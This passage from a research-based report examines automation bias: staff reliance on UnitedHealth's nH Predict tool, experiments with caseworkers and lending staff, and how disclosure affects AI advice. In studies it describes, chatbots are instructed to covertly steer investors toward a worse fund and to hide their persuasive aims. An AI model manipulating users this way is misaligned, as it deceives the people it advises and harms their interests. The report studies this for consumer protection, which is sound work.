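Staff can treat an estimate as binding even when no written rule makes it so. Employers can bring this about by setting performance targets, by making departures from the estimate laborious to justify, or by having coverage end on the estimated date unless someone acts.

The evidence for targets is the most specific. Potter, citing the health news site STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day estimate, 1% is about five hours, which would leave almost no room for judgement if naviHealth applied the target to each patient. If it applied the target to a coordinator's average, the coordinator could let one patient stay three days longer only if others left early. Either way, the risk of discipline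 would have given coordinators a reason to follow the estimate whether or not it was right.

UnitedHealth denies the allegation that staff had to follow the tool or lose their jobs, and has offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused. But the reported target concerned length of stay, and directors' pay is weak evidence about the pressure on coordinators. UnitedHealth also argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant because coordinators cannot refuse coverage. However, coordinators decide which cases go to a medical director, who can. A coordinator who has to match the estimate has a reason to refer a patient as the projected date approaches, and the director may then refuse coverage without consulting nH Predict.

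There is less evidence that staff had to justify departing from the estimate. Such a requirement would give a tired employee a reason to accept an estimate she doubted, since following it would take no explanation. The plaintiffs allege a more direct pressure, the threat of dismissal. UnitedHealth's formal procedure should make it easier for coordinators to approve a longer stay than to end one, because they can approve it themselves but must involve a doctor to end it. A strict length-of-stay target could cancel that advantage.

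Part of the evidence on default dates comes from the company itself, which says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, though each coordinator remains responsible for the schedule and relies on clinical judgement. Coverage need not end on the review date, because the coordinator can approve more days, but the date determines when someone first considers whether coverage should stop.

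The timing of the first review alone could change outcomes. Suppose that each review has a one in four chance of ending coverage, whatever the patient's condition, and that reviews are weekly once they start. A patient first reviewed on day 14 will have had up to three reviews by day 28, and a 58% chance of losing coverage. If a longer estimate had delayed the first review to day 21, she would have had at most two, and a 44% chance. The estimate would change her chance of losing coverage by 14 percentage points even if no doctor ever saw it. Real reviews depend on how the patient is recovering, so the effect could be much smaller. Medicare also requires nursing facilities to assess patients periodically, so some reviews would happen whatever the estimate.

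The estimate could also influence the doctors directly, through automation bias. UnitedHealth says that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict, but this does not rule out that they see its estimates. A doctor's signature also does not prove that the doctor judged the case. According to Potter, the complaint in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

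The public record partly supports two of these routes. Reported evidence points to a strict target, which UnitedHealth has not accepted, and the company acknowledges that the estimate influences review dates. Neither shows how often coverage stopped on or near the projected day. naviHealth's records should show this, and they could also be used to calculate something like an override rate, the share of patients whose coverage continued past the estimate. A low rate would not prove that reviewers relied on the estimate, however.

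### The federal rule and the claims that survived

Under the federal regulation 42 CFR 422.101, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota describes it, a Medicare Advantage insurer must determine whether care is reasonable or necessary, and must consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. An insurer that stopped paying on day 16 simply because similar patients had left by then would not be doing this. But the rule would not obviously prevent the insurer from using the same estimate to book a home nurse.

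In court, though, the regulations hurt the plaintiffs' case, because the Medicare Act displaces state law on subjects that federal Medicare standards cover. On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of their seven state-law claims for this reason, including those for insurance bad faith and unfair competition. To decide the bad faith claim, for example, he would have had to rule on whether it was reasonable to refuse coverage and to use nH Predict in doing so, and federal standards govern how insurers make coverage decisions.

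The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that courts read into contracts. They rest on a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". The documents did not mention artificial intelligence. Judge Tunheim reasoned that a court would not need to apply Medicare's standards to compare this promise with what the company did. In June 2025 he confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the documents' terms.

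This makes the case narrower than much of the coverage suggests. It will not settle whether nH Predict is accurate or whether insurers may use such tools. An insurer whose documents did not specify who makes decisions might have faced no claim of this kind, and other insurers can reword theirs. The court will probably have to determine what it means for clinicians to "make" a decision. It has not yet said how much reliance on an estimate would break UnitedHealth's promise, or whether a doctor's final review would be enough to keep it.

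Patients normally have to complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim excused them because patients allegedly kept facing new refusals after winning appeals, which would make appealing futile, and because patients who went without care had suffered harm that later payment could not repair. At this stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not rule on whether UnitedHealth did these things.

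### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence about reliance on nH Predict. It asked to limit the first stage of disclosure to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who manages disclosure in the lawsuit, refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ruled on what the company must hand over.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
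|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for the types of hospital where it does not use the tool |
| Staff | Performance measures, pay criteria and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |
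| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on post-acute claims and projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into AI tools in post-acute claims | Internal inquiries into its other algorithms or AI tools |

She also ordered the company to produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and to name the board's members.

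The staff records most directly concern reliance on the tool, because they should show whether the 1% target existed, whom it applied to and what happened to people who missed it. They may be incomplete, since UnitedHealth says that managers' notes are not part of personnel files. The documents from before July 2019 should allow a comparison of practice with and without the tool, although naviHealth's other changes would complicate it. Withholding the source code makes it harder for the plaintiffs to test the estimates, but it matters less for a claim about who made the decisions.

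UnitedHealth's lawyers said it was difficult to collect records that go back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. In May, *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) gave the company a further extension to comply.

### The case at the end of 2026

In the latest dispute, the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for their insurance, because they would not have paid the same premiums had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). On this theory, customers were paying partly for a human decision. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected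 that UnitedHealth had waited too long. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

The lawsuit is a proposed class action: the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the same position, but the court has not certified a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set 6 December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. These dates may change, because in September Elkins postponed the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October and told both sides to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

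Whether the court certifies the class will probably also depend on how much the company relied on the estimate. The proposed class covers people who lost benefits "due to" nH Predict since November 2019. If coordinators across the company worked to the same target, the plaintiffs could use the same evidence for every class member. If medical directors judged each patient individually, as UnitedHealth says, the court might have to examine thousands of refusals one by one to find out which ones the estimate caused.

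## Caseworkers and bank staff shown machine advice

The court in the UnitedHealth case may have to work out from old records how much staff relied on nH Predict. Experimenters can measure reliance more easily, because they can choose what a tool recommends and then observe what people do. Two recent experiments did this with people who work in benefits, banking and hiring. When a chatbot gave Los Angeles caseworkers a wrong suggestion, their chance of answering correctly fell by half. Bank and personnel staff in Germany and Italy went against their tool's strongest recommendations nearly half the time, but the tool still changed which applicants they chose.

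### Food assistance questions in Los Angeles

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants turn to caseworkers at nonprofit organisations, who may have to know a dozen or more programmes. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested whether a chatbot would make these caseworkers more accurate. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers with an average of four years' experience.

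Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. One question asked whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A pensioner can deduct this cost, but a younger client without a disability can't. The questions were meant to be difficult, and the researchers based them partly on records of errors in real SNAP cases. Two specialists confirmed each answer.

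A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. Language models wrote the suggestions, but the researchers selected them in advance and so controlled how many were wrong. The least accurate version was wrong on 21 of the 45 questions (53% accuracy), and the most accurate was never wrong.

Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly, where guessing would have given 20% to 25%. Their scores were 57.1% with the least accurate chatbots (53% to 73% correct), 73.2% with the middle group (80% to 93%), and 76.3% with the most accurate (96% to 100%). Even poor chatbots helped on average, because the caseworkers did not know many of the answers. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without.

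### The effect of a wrong suggestion

For 35 of the questions, the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion as well as a correct one. These questions were harder than the rest, and caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of them right. Caseworkers got 72.9% right when shown a correct suggestion and 18.5% when shown a wrong one.

The chatbot's decision influence follows from these figures if the correct answer is option A:

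decision influence = 72.9% − 18.5% = 54.4 percentage points

If nobody reacted against the chatbot, about 18 answers in every 100 would be right whatever it suggested, and 27 would be wrong even if it suggested the correct answer. The other 54 or so would depend on its suggestion.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gosciak and colleagues' results. The break-even accuracy is how often the chatbot must be right before caseworkers do better with it than without it.

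| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Decision influence | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 55.7 points | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56.9 points | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 54.5 points | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 54.4 points | 36% |

If a chatbot answers a share *q* of easy questions correctly, caseworkers' accuracy on those questions is 29.7 + 55.7*q* percent, which reaches 75 percent when *q* is 0.81. This formula assumes that caseworkers follow an accurate chatbot as readily as an inaccurate one, which is roughly what they did.

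The chatbot influenced caseworkers almost equally at every level of difficulty, but they had much more accuracy to lose on questions they could already answer. A chatbot that is right three-quarters of the time would raise their accuracy on hard questions from 22% to about 54% but lower it on easy ones from 75% to about 71%.

The result for easy questions is the least certain. There were only four, and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group had done well on them. Some of that success may have been luck, in which case the true fall is smaller than the measured fall from 75% to 29.7%. The researchers also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find, so a real chatbot's mistakes may be easier to spot.

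### Why the best chatbots helped less than they could have

The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions. Their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality, but some caseworkers were more inclined to agree than others.

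Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was wide above 90%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Moving from the middle group of chatbots to the best added only about 3 points to caseworkers' scores.

The caseworkers with the best chatbots scored 76.3%, so they must have rejected roughly a quarter of the suggestions, nearly always wrongly. On hard questions, those with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers.

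Gosciak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of trust, and consider unused correct suggestions a much bigger problem than wrong ones as chatbots improve. They propose telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is, or quoting the relevant policy so they can check the answer. Quoting the policy seems safer. Greater trust alone would also make caseworkers follow wrong suggestions more often, but with a quotation they can tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, if they have time to read it.

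Which problem is bigger also depends on the chatbot. One that the company Nava had built for caseworkers in Los Angeles answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 76% on open-ended versions, which are closer to what a caseworker would type. A score of 76% is above the break-even point for hard questions but below it for easy ones. Newer models would probably do better.

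The caseworkers in this experiment only advise applicants. Staff at a government agency decide who is eligible, and they may catch some of the caseworkers' errors. If a caseworker wrongly tells a client to claim a deduction, the agency can refuse it. But if she wrongly tells a pensioner that fares to the hospital don't count, the pensioner will probably leave them off the form, and the agency won't know there was anything to correct.

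Agency staff might also respond differently to a chatbot, because they have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programmes. The caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and 4% were very familiar with the material. More than a third of the caseworkers failed an attention check, although excluding them gave similar results.

### Lending and hiring staff with a biased tool

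The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, examined whether human review removes discrimination from AI recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. The hiring staff had to choose people who would be good at the sums, and the bank staff had to choose people who would repay the most. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, based on gender, age, nationality, education,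 income and an interview score. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

One group of 460 professionals chose without help. A second group of 474 saw grades from a "fair" model, which did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told participants who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and said that they were free to disregard the grades. They also warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

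Human review did not remove the discrimination. Participants with the generic model chose Italians less often than participants with no model, and they followed its advice as readily as other participants followed the fair model's.

The effect on women is less clear. Participants without a model slightly favoured women, who had about a 54% chance of being chosen over otherwise similar men. This advantage disappeared with the fair model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the generic model turned the advantage into discrimination against women. The full report's summary gives the same result, but one passage in its detailed results describes only a reduced bias against men, so the reversal may be small.

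Participants also made unfair decisions with the fair model. German participants were still biased against Italians, and people who had said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans acted on those preferences about as much with a model as without one.

All this happened even though the models had little influence. When a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. If they were equally likely to follow the model whichever applicant it favoured, they would have chosen the same applicant 45% of the time when it favoured the other. On that assumption, the decision influence is about 10 percentage points, compared with 54 for the chatbot in Los Angeles. Some of the 10 points may reflect the applicants' own qualities, because the researchers did not assign the grades at random.

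The participants' choices were no better than random, so their override rate of 45% is not proof of careful oversight. Bank staff recovered between 107 and 110 points per loan on average, with or without a model. They would have recovered 115 by following the fair model and 120 by following the generic, discriminatory one. These potential gains are probably overstated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants. Still, the discriminatory model was more profitable to follow, which could give a bank a reason to keep it.

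Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept automated advice, rather than automation bias. But the participants had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. Those given the generic model rated it as fair as others rated the fair model, even though the researchers had told them it was not fair. This is a reason to be cautious when an organisation says its staff do not rely on a tool, even if the staff sincerely believe it.

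In later interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion, but in an artificial setting. Participants predicted how well strangers did at arithmetic or how generous they were from six facts, with a few euros at stake. A loan officer has a fuller file and more reason to read it, but she also has other applicants waiting and a manager who may expect her to follow the system's advice.

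The caseworkers followed their tool much more than the bank and hiring staff did, and the reason is unclear. The SNAP questions had definite answers that many caseworkers did not know, and the chatbot gave its suggestions in full sentences. The German and Italian staff saw plus and minus signs, and were making a judgement for which they may have trusted their instincts. Neither experiment's participants could reliably tell good advice from bad.

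### When people are more likely to follow wrong advice

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Requiring some participants to correct any figure they marked as wrong made them less likely to challenge the figures and more likely to accept wrong ones. This suggests that requiring staff to justify every departure from a recommendation would also make them accept more wrong recommendations.

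The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier. Sceptics found more of the errors and were more accurate overall. In Los Angeles, by contrast, caseworkers who thought their chatbot was accurate scored higher. This is probably because Beck and colleagues' participants could look up the right number in the company's table, whereas the caseworkers had no rulebook to consult. On their own, the caseworkers did about as well as the worst chatbot, so those who agreed with the chatbot more often usually scored better.

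Expertise and realistic tasks seem to reduce automation bias considerably. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments on AI-assisted data analysis, including nine that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also tested experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

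The studies are few, and they differ in more than their participants. Many of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact and may increase reliance on the advice. So although the review suggests that laboratory results with online workers exaggerate the problem for experienced staff, it does not show by how much.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The system improved their accuracy overall, but wrong advice led them to reverse a correct judgement about 7% of the time. More experienced experts relied on the system less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

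In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested.

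Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone is an expert in this sense. The Los Angeles caseworkers were professionals, but few knew the tested rules well. The chatbot influenced them as much on the easy questions, which most could answer alone, as on the hard ones. Four questions are too few to overturn the evidence from the review, but they are a reason not to assume that a caseworker will ignore a chatbot whenever she knows better.

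### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

The pathologists and the cadets made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas the caseworkers saw the suggestion with the question. This may partly explain why the caseworkers followed wrong advice so often. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI system when they see its recommendation before forming a view. When they form a view first and use the system to check it, they can use it more appropriately and decide more accurately.

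For numerical estimates, a first judgement also lets researchers measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse expects a patient to need 30 days in a nursing facility, sees an estimate of 16 and settles on 23. She has moved 7 of the 14 days towards the estimate, so the weight she gave it is 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the estimate and 1 if she had adopted it.

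*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, but in one study general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved 54% of the way. The paper also reports that pathologists gave an AI system's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, and more when they were short of time. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, but it is a mistake when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement and she can't tell.

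Asking staff to judge a case before they see the recommendation takes time, and they may still abandon a correct answer, as some of the pathologists did. But it leaves a record of their initial judgment. If naviHealth's staff had written down their own estimate of each patient's stay before opening nH Predict, the parties in the UnitedHealth case would have much better evidence of the tool's influence.

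### Equal accuracy with different errors

A recommendation can also change which mistakes people make without changing how many. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 insurance claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The first catches 35 of the fraudulent claims and accuses 5 honest customers. The second catches 45 and accuses 15 honest customers. Both make 20 mistakes, but the second accuses three times as many honest people.

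Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that accuracy combines. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well someone tells fraudulent claims from honest ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence she needs before she calls a claim fraudulent. If *H* is the share of fraudulent claims she catches and *F* the share of honest claims she wrongly flags, then:

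*d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. For the first reviewer, *H* is 70% and *F* is 10%, which gives a *d′* of about 1.81 and a *c* of 0.38. For the second, *H* is 90% and *F* is 30%, which gives the same *d′* but a *c* of −0.38. The reviewers are equally good at telling fraud from other cases, but the second needs less evidence to allege it.

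*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind in an experiment with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the system but saw no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion, which measures how much evidence a person needs before saying yes, was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone, and 0.34 lower when the system also explained its recommendation.

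Participants who knew more about the task did better, but their criterion shifted just as much. They were members of the public who were good at word puzzles, so this does not contradict the evidence that professionals resist wrong advice on familiar work. An insurer that checks only whether its reviewers are as accurate as before could therefore miss a rise in false accusations. It would need to count wrongly refused and wrongly paid claims separately to detect the rise.

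Participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people working alone. They also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

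## A bank chatbot and the worse of two funds

The people in those experiments were mostly judging someone else's case, but the borrower with the boiler was choosing for herself. An online experiment at the University of Bayreuth comes closer to her situation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked investors to choose between two funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money. A chatbot's promotion determined what about half of them chose. Telling investors that the chatbot's provider had a financial interest did not measurably weaken the effect.

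### Why one fund was always worse

Researchers can rarely call a financial choice a mistake. Someone who keeps her savings in cash will probably earn less than someone who buys shares, but she may dislike risk. Choosing a dominated option, like the 14% loan, is an exception because no taste for risk can justify it. In the experiment, both funds tracked the same invented share index, so they carried the same risk and differed only in their fees.

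Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. She chose one amount, from 15 to 100 units, to put into the index every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. She saw the exact fees and chose a fund only after she had set the amount.

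Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. If she invests *x* units per period, she ends up with:

fund A: (*x* − 2) × 0.91 × *G*

fund B: (*x* − 6) × 0.97 × *G*

*G* is what six purchases of one unit each would be worth at the end, before the percentage fee. It depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and cancels out. The funds are equal when 0.91*x* − 1.82 = 0.97*x* − 5.82, which gives *x* = 4 ÷ 0.06, or about 66.7 units. Fund A is better for anyone who invests less than that, and fund B for anyone who invests more.

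At 45 units per period, fund A leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.13 units of each purchase, before returns, and fund B leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.83. At 100 units, fund A leaves 89.18 and fund B leaves 91.18. Returns change the size of the gap but not which fund is ahead, so neither a cautious nor a bold investor has a reason to choose B at 45 units. If the index rose in all six periods, the investor with 45 units per period would have about 649 units in fund A or 627 in fund B. If it fell in all six, she would have 165 in A or 160 in B.

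The better fund was still hard to spot because each fund was cheaper on one of the two fees. A shortcut was to express the purchase fee as a percentage of the amount invested and add it to the other fee. At 45 units, this gives 13.4% for fund A and 16.3% for fund B. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### What the chatbot had instructions to do

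The final sample was 3,700 people, recruited in April and May 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 2,300 chose a fund and the other 1,400 played advisers or the bank. One group of 300 investors had no advice. Three other groups had 600 investors each. One used a neutrally presented chatbot, one used a chatbot presented as their bank's, and one talked to other participants acting as advisers. The last group, of 200, talked to professional financial advisers.

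Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that the researchers picked for its quick replies. They randomly assigned the chatbot a fund to promote to each investor. They told it to steer the investor "subtly" towards that fund if she asked for a recommendation or seemed undecided, and never to mention that it was committed to one. It had to answer in at most three short sentences and could calculate only if she asked. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally for the better fund, it was right in 99% of 1,000 trials, so the bad advice came from the instructions rather than a lack of ability.

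This is close to a test of framing. Each fund had one lower fee, so the chatbot could make either look attractive by emphasizing that fee, without saying anything false. But it could also tell the investor outright that the worse fund was the better choice, which goes beyond framing, and the results don't separate the two effects.

### How far each adviser moved investors

The last column gives each adviser's decision influence, the difference between the two shares.

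| Adviser | Chose better fund when adviser promoted it | Chose better fund when adviser promoted the worse one | Decision influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Professional advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |
| Lay advisers | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

If nobody reacted against it, the neutral chatbot determined the choice of about 53 in every 100 investors. The Los Angeles chatbot had about the same influence over caseworkers.

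The neutral chatbot's advice still fell short of a de facto decision, because investors chose the fund it recommended 87% of the time when that fund was the better one but only about 66% of the time when it was the worse one. Some of those who rejected the bad advice presumably did so because they had worked out the fees.

If a chatbot promoted the better fund to a share *q* of investors and the worse fund to the rest, 34.4 + 52.8*q* percent of all investors would choose the better one. This exceeds the 63.7% who chose it without a chatbot only when *q* is above about 0.55. In the experiment *q* was close to a half, so the neutral chatbot left investors as a whole slightly worse off than no chatbot. A bank whose most profitable product suited most of its customers could pass this test without trying to, while its chatbot steered the remaining customers toward a worse product.

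### Investors who did well on their own

Greubel and colleagues also split the investors by the amount they invested. Those who invested 67 units or more, for whom fund B was better, chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice and 48.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A. Those who invested less chose correctly 28.1% of the time without advice and 74.4% of the time when the neutral chatbot promoted fund A, the better fund for them.

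The large investors scored higher on financial literacy and were less averse to risk. *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a University of Bayreuth press release on the study, concludes that biased advice can lead even financially capable people away from correct choices they would otherwise have made.

Many of the large investors who chose the better fund without advice may have been right by luck. Without advice, 88% of the large investors chose fund B, but so did 72% of the small investors, for whom it was the worse fund. Most people in both groups seem to have chosen the fund with the lower percentage fee, a habit that Greubel and colleagues mention as a possible explanation. About 60% of the investors without advice put in enough for fund B to be better, so always choosing B would have been right about 60% of the time, only slightly less than the 63.7% they achieved. An investor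 who is right by luck has little basis for disagreeing with a chatbot that praises the other fund.

### Why the bank's interest made no measurable difference

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant represented the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more sceptical. But when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of them chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who used the neutral chatbot.

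The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. Its margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the disclosure could have protected up to 9 investors in every 100, or done slight harm. The disclosure also came with the bank's name. If investors trusted a bank more than an anonymous chatbot but trusted it less once they heard about the bonus, the two reactions could have cancelled each other out. Separating them would require another group that knew the chatbot belonged to a bank but didn't know about the bonus.

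The most likely reason for the weak response is that investors could do little with what they learned. The instructions left out the size of the bonus and which fund would trigger it. An investor who heard the chatbot praise fund A could suspect a motive, but she couldn't tell whether the bank gained from A or from B. If she ignored the advice, she had to compare the two fees herself, and a third of the people who tried that alone got it wrong.

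Research on human advisers had already found such weaknesses. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that people who hear of a conflict of interest often have no idea how much it has distorted the advice, so they ignore the disclosure or discount the advice too little. Disclosure can even increase compliance. In one of their experiments, people chose between two die rolls for prizes, and some advisers earned a reward only if the chooser took the clearly worse roll. Of the choosers who received bad advice, 52% followed it when the adviser didn't disclose the reward and 81% when the adviser did. Choosers who were told about the reward trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt or denying the adviser the prize.

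That awkwardness probably played little part in Bayreuth. Loewenstein and colleagues found that the pressure eased when the disclosure came from an outside source or when people chose in private. Both were true of the fund investors, who read about the bonus in the experiment's instructions and chose on a screen.

A more specific disclosure can work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when it carried no label, and by 13.1 points when a banner identified it as AI. Almost everyone already knew they were talking to a machine, so the banner added nothing. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, who also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the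 order to hide its aim. Because this group saw the instructions together, the experiment does not show which part mattered, and opinions about policy may be easier to defend than a choice between fees. Still, this group knew what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of, unlike the fund investors. The bank's disclosure was more like the "Sponsored" label that Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested on shoppers in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, which also didn't significantly reduce persuasion.

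Halving a chatbot's influence hurts investors when its advice is good. Suppose a disclosure halved the neutral chatbot's effect in both directions. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, about 49% of investors would choose the better one, up from 34%. When it promoted the better fund, the share would fall from 87% to about 75%.

An American mortgage study found that disclosing a broker's payment can lead borrowers to choose the more expensive loan. In 2004, the government was considering whether to make mortgage brokers reveal the payments they received from lenders. For *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, showed about 500 recent borrowers the costs of two loans. Some borrowers also saw the broker's payment on the cheaper loan. Of those who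 did not see the payment, 85% to 94% chose the cheaper loan, compared with 60% to 70% of those who did, depending on the wording. Many borrowers wrongly concluded that the loan with the disclosed payment cost more. Lacko and Pappalardo recommended clearer information about the cost of the loan itself.

The same remedy would suit the two funds. A line stating that 45 units per period leaves 39.13 per purchase in fund A and 37.83 in fund B would help an investor whichever fund the chatbot promoted. It would also help when nobody intends to mislead. Cain and Banker (2020) point out in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments most favourable to disclosure made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying. Much real bias is unintentional. If the boiler assistant omitted the 9% loan because of a gap in its documents, the bank might have no ulterior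 motive to disclose, but the borrower would still overpay.

### Human advisers and the chat transcripts

Lay advisers, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote, influenced investors much less than the chatbots did. Out of every 100 investors, they persuaded about 10 fewer than the bank's chatbot did to take the better fund, and about 14 fewer to take the worse one.

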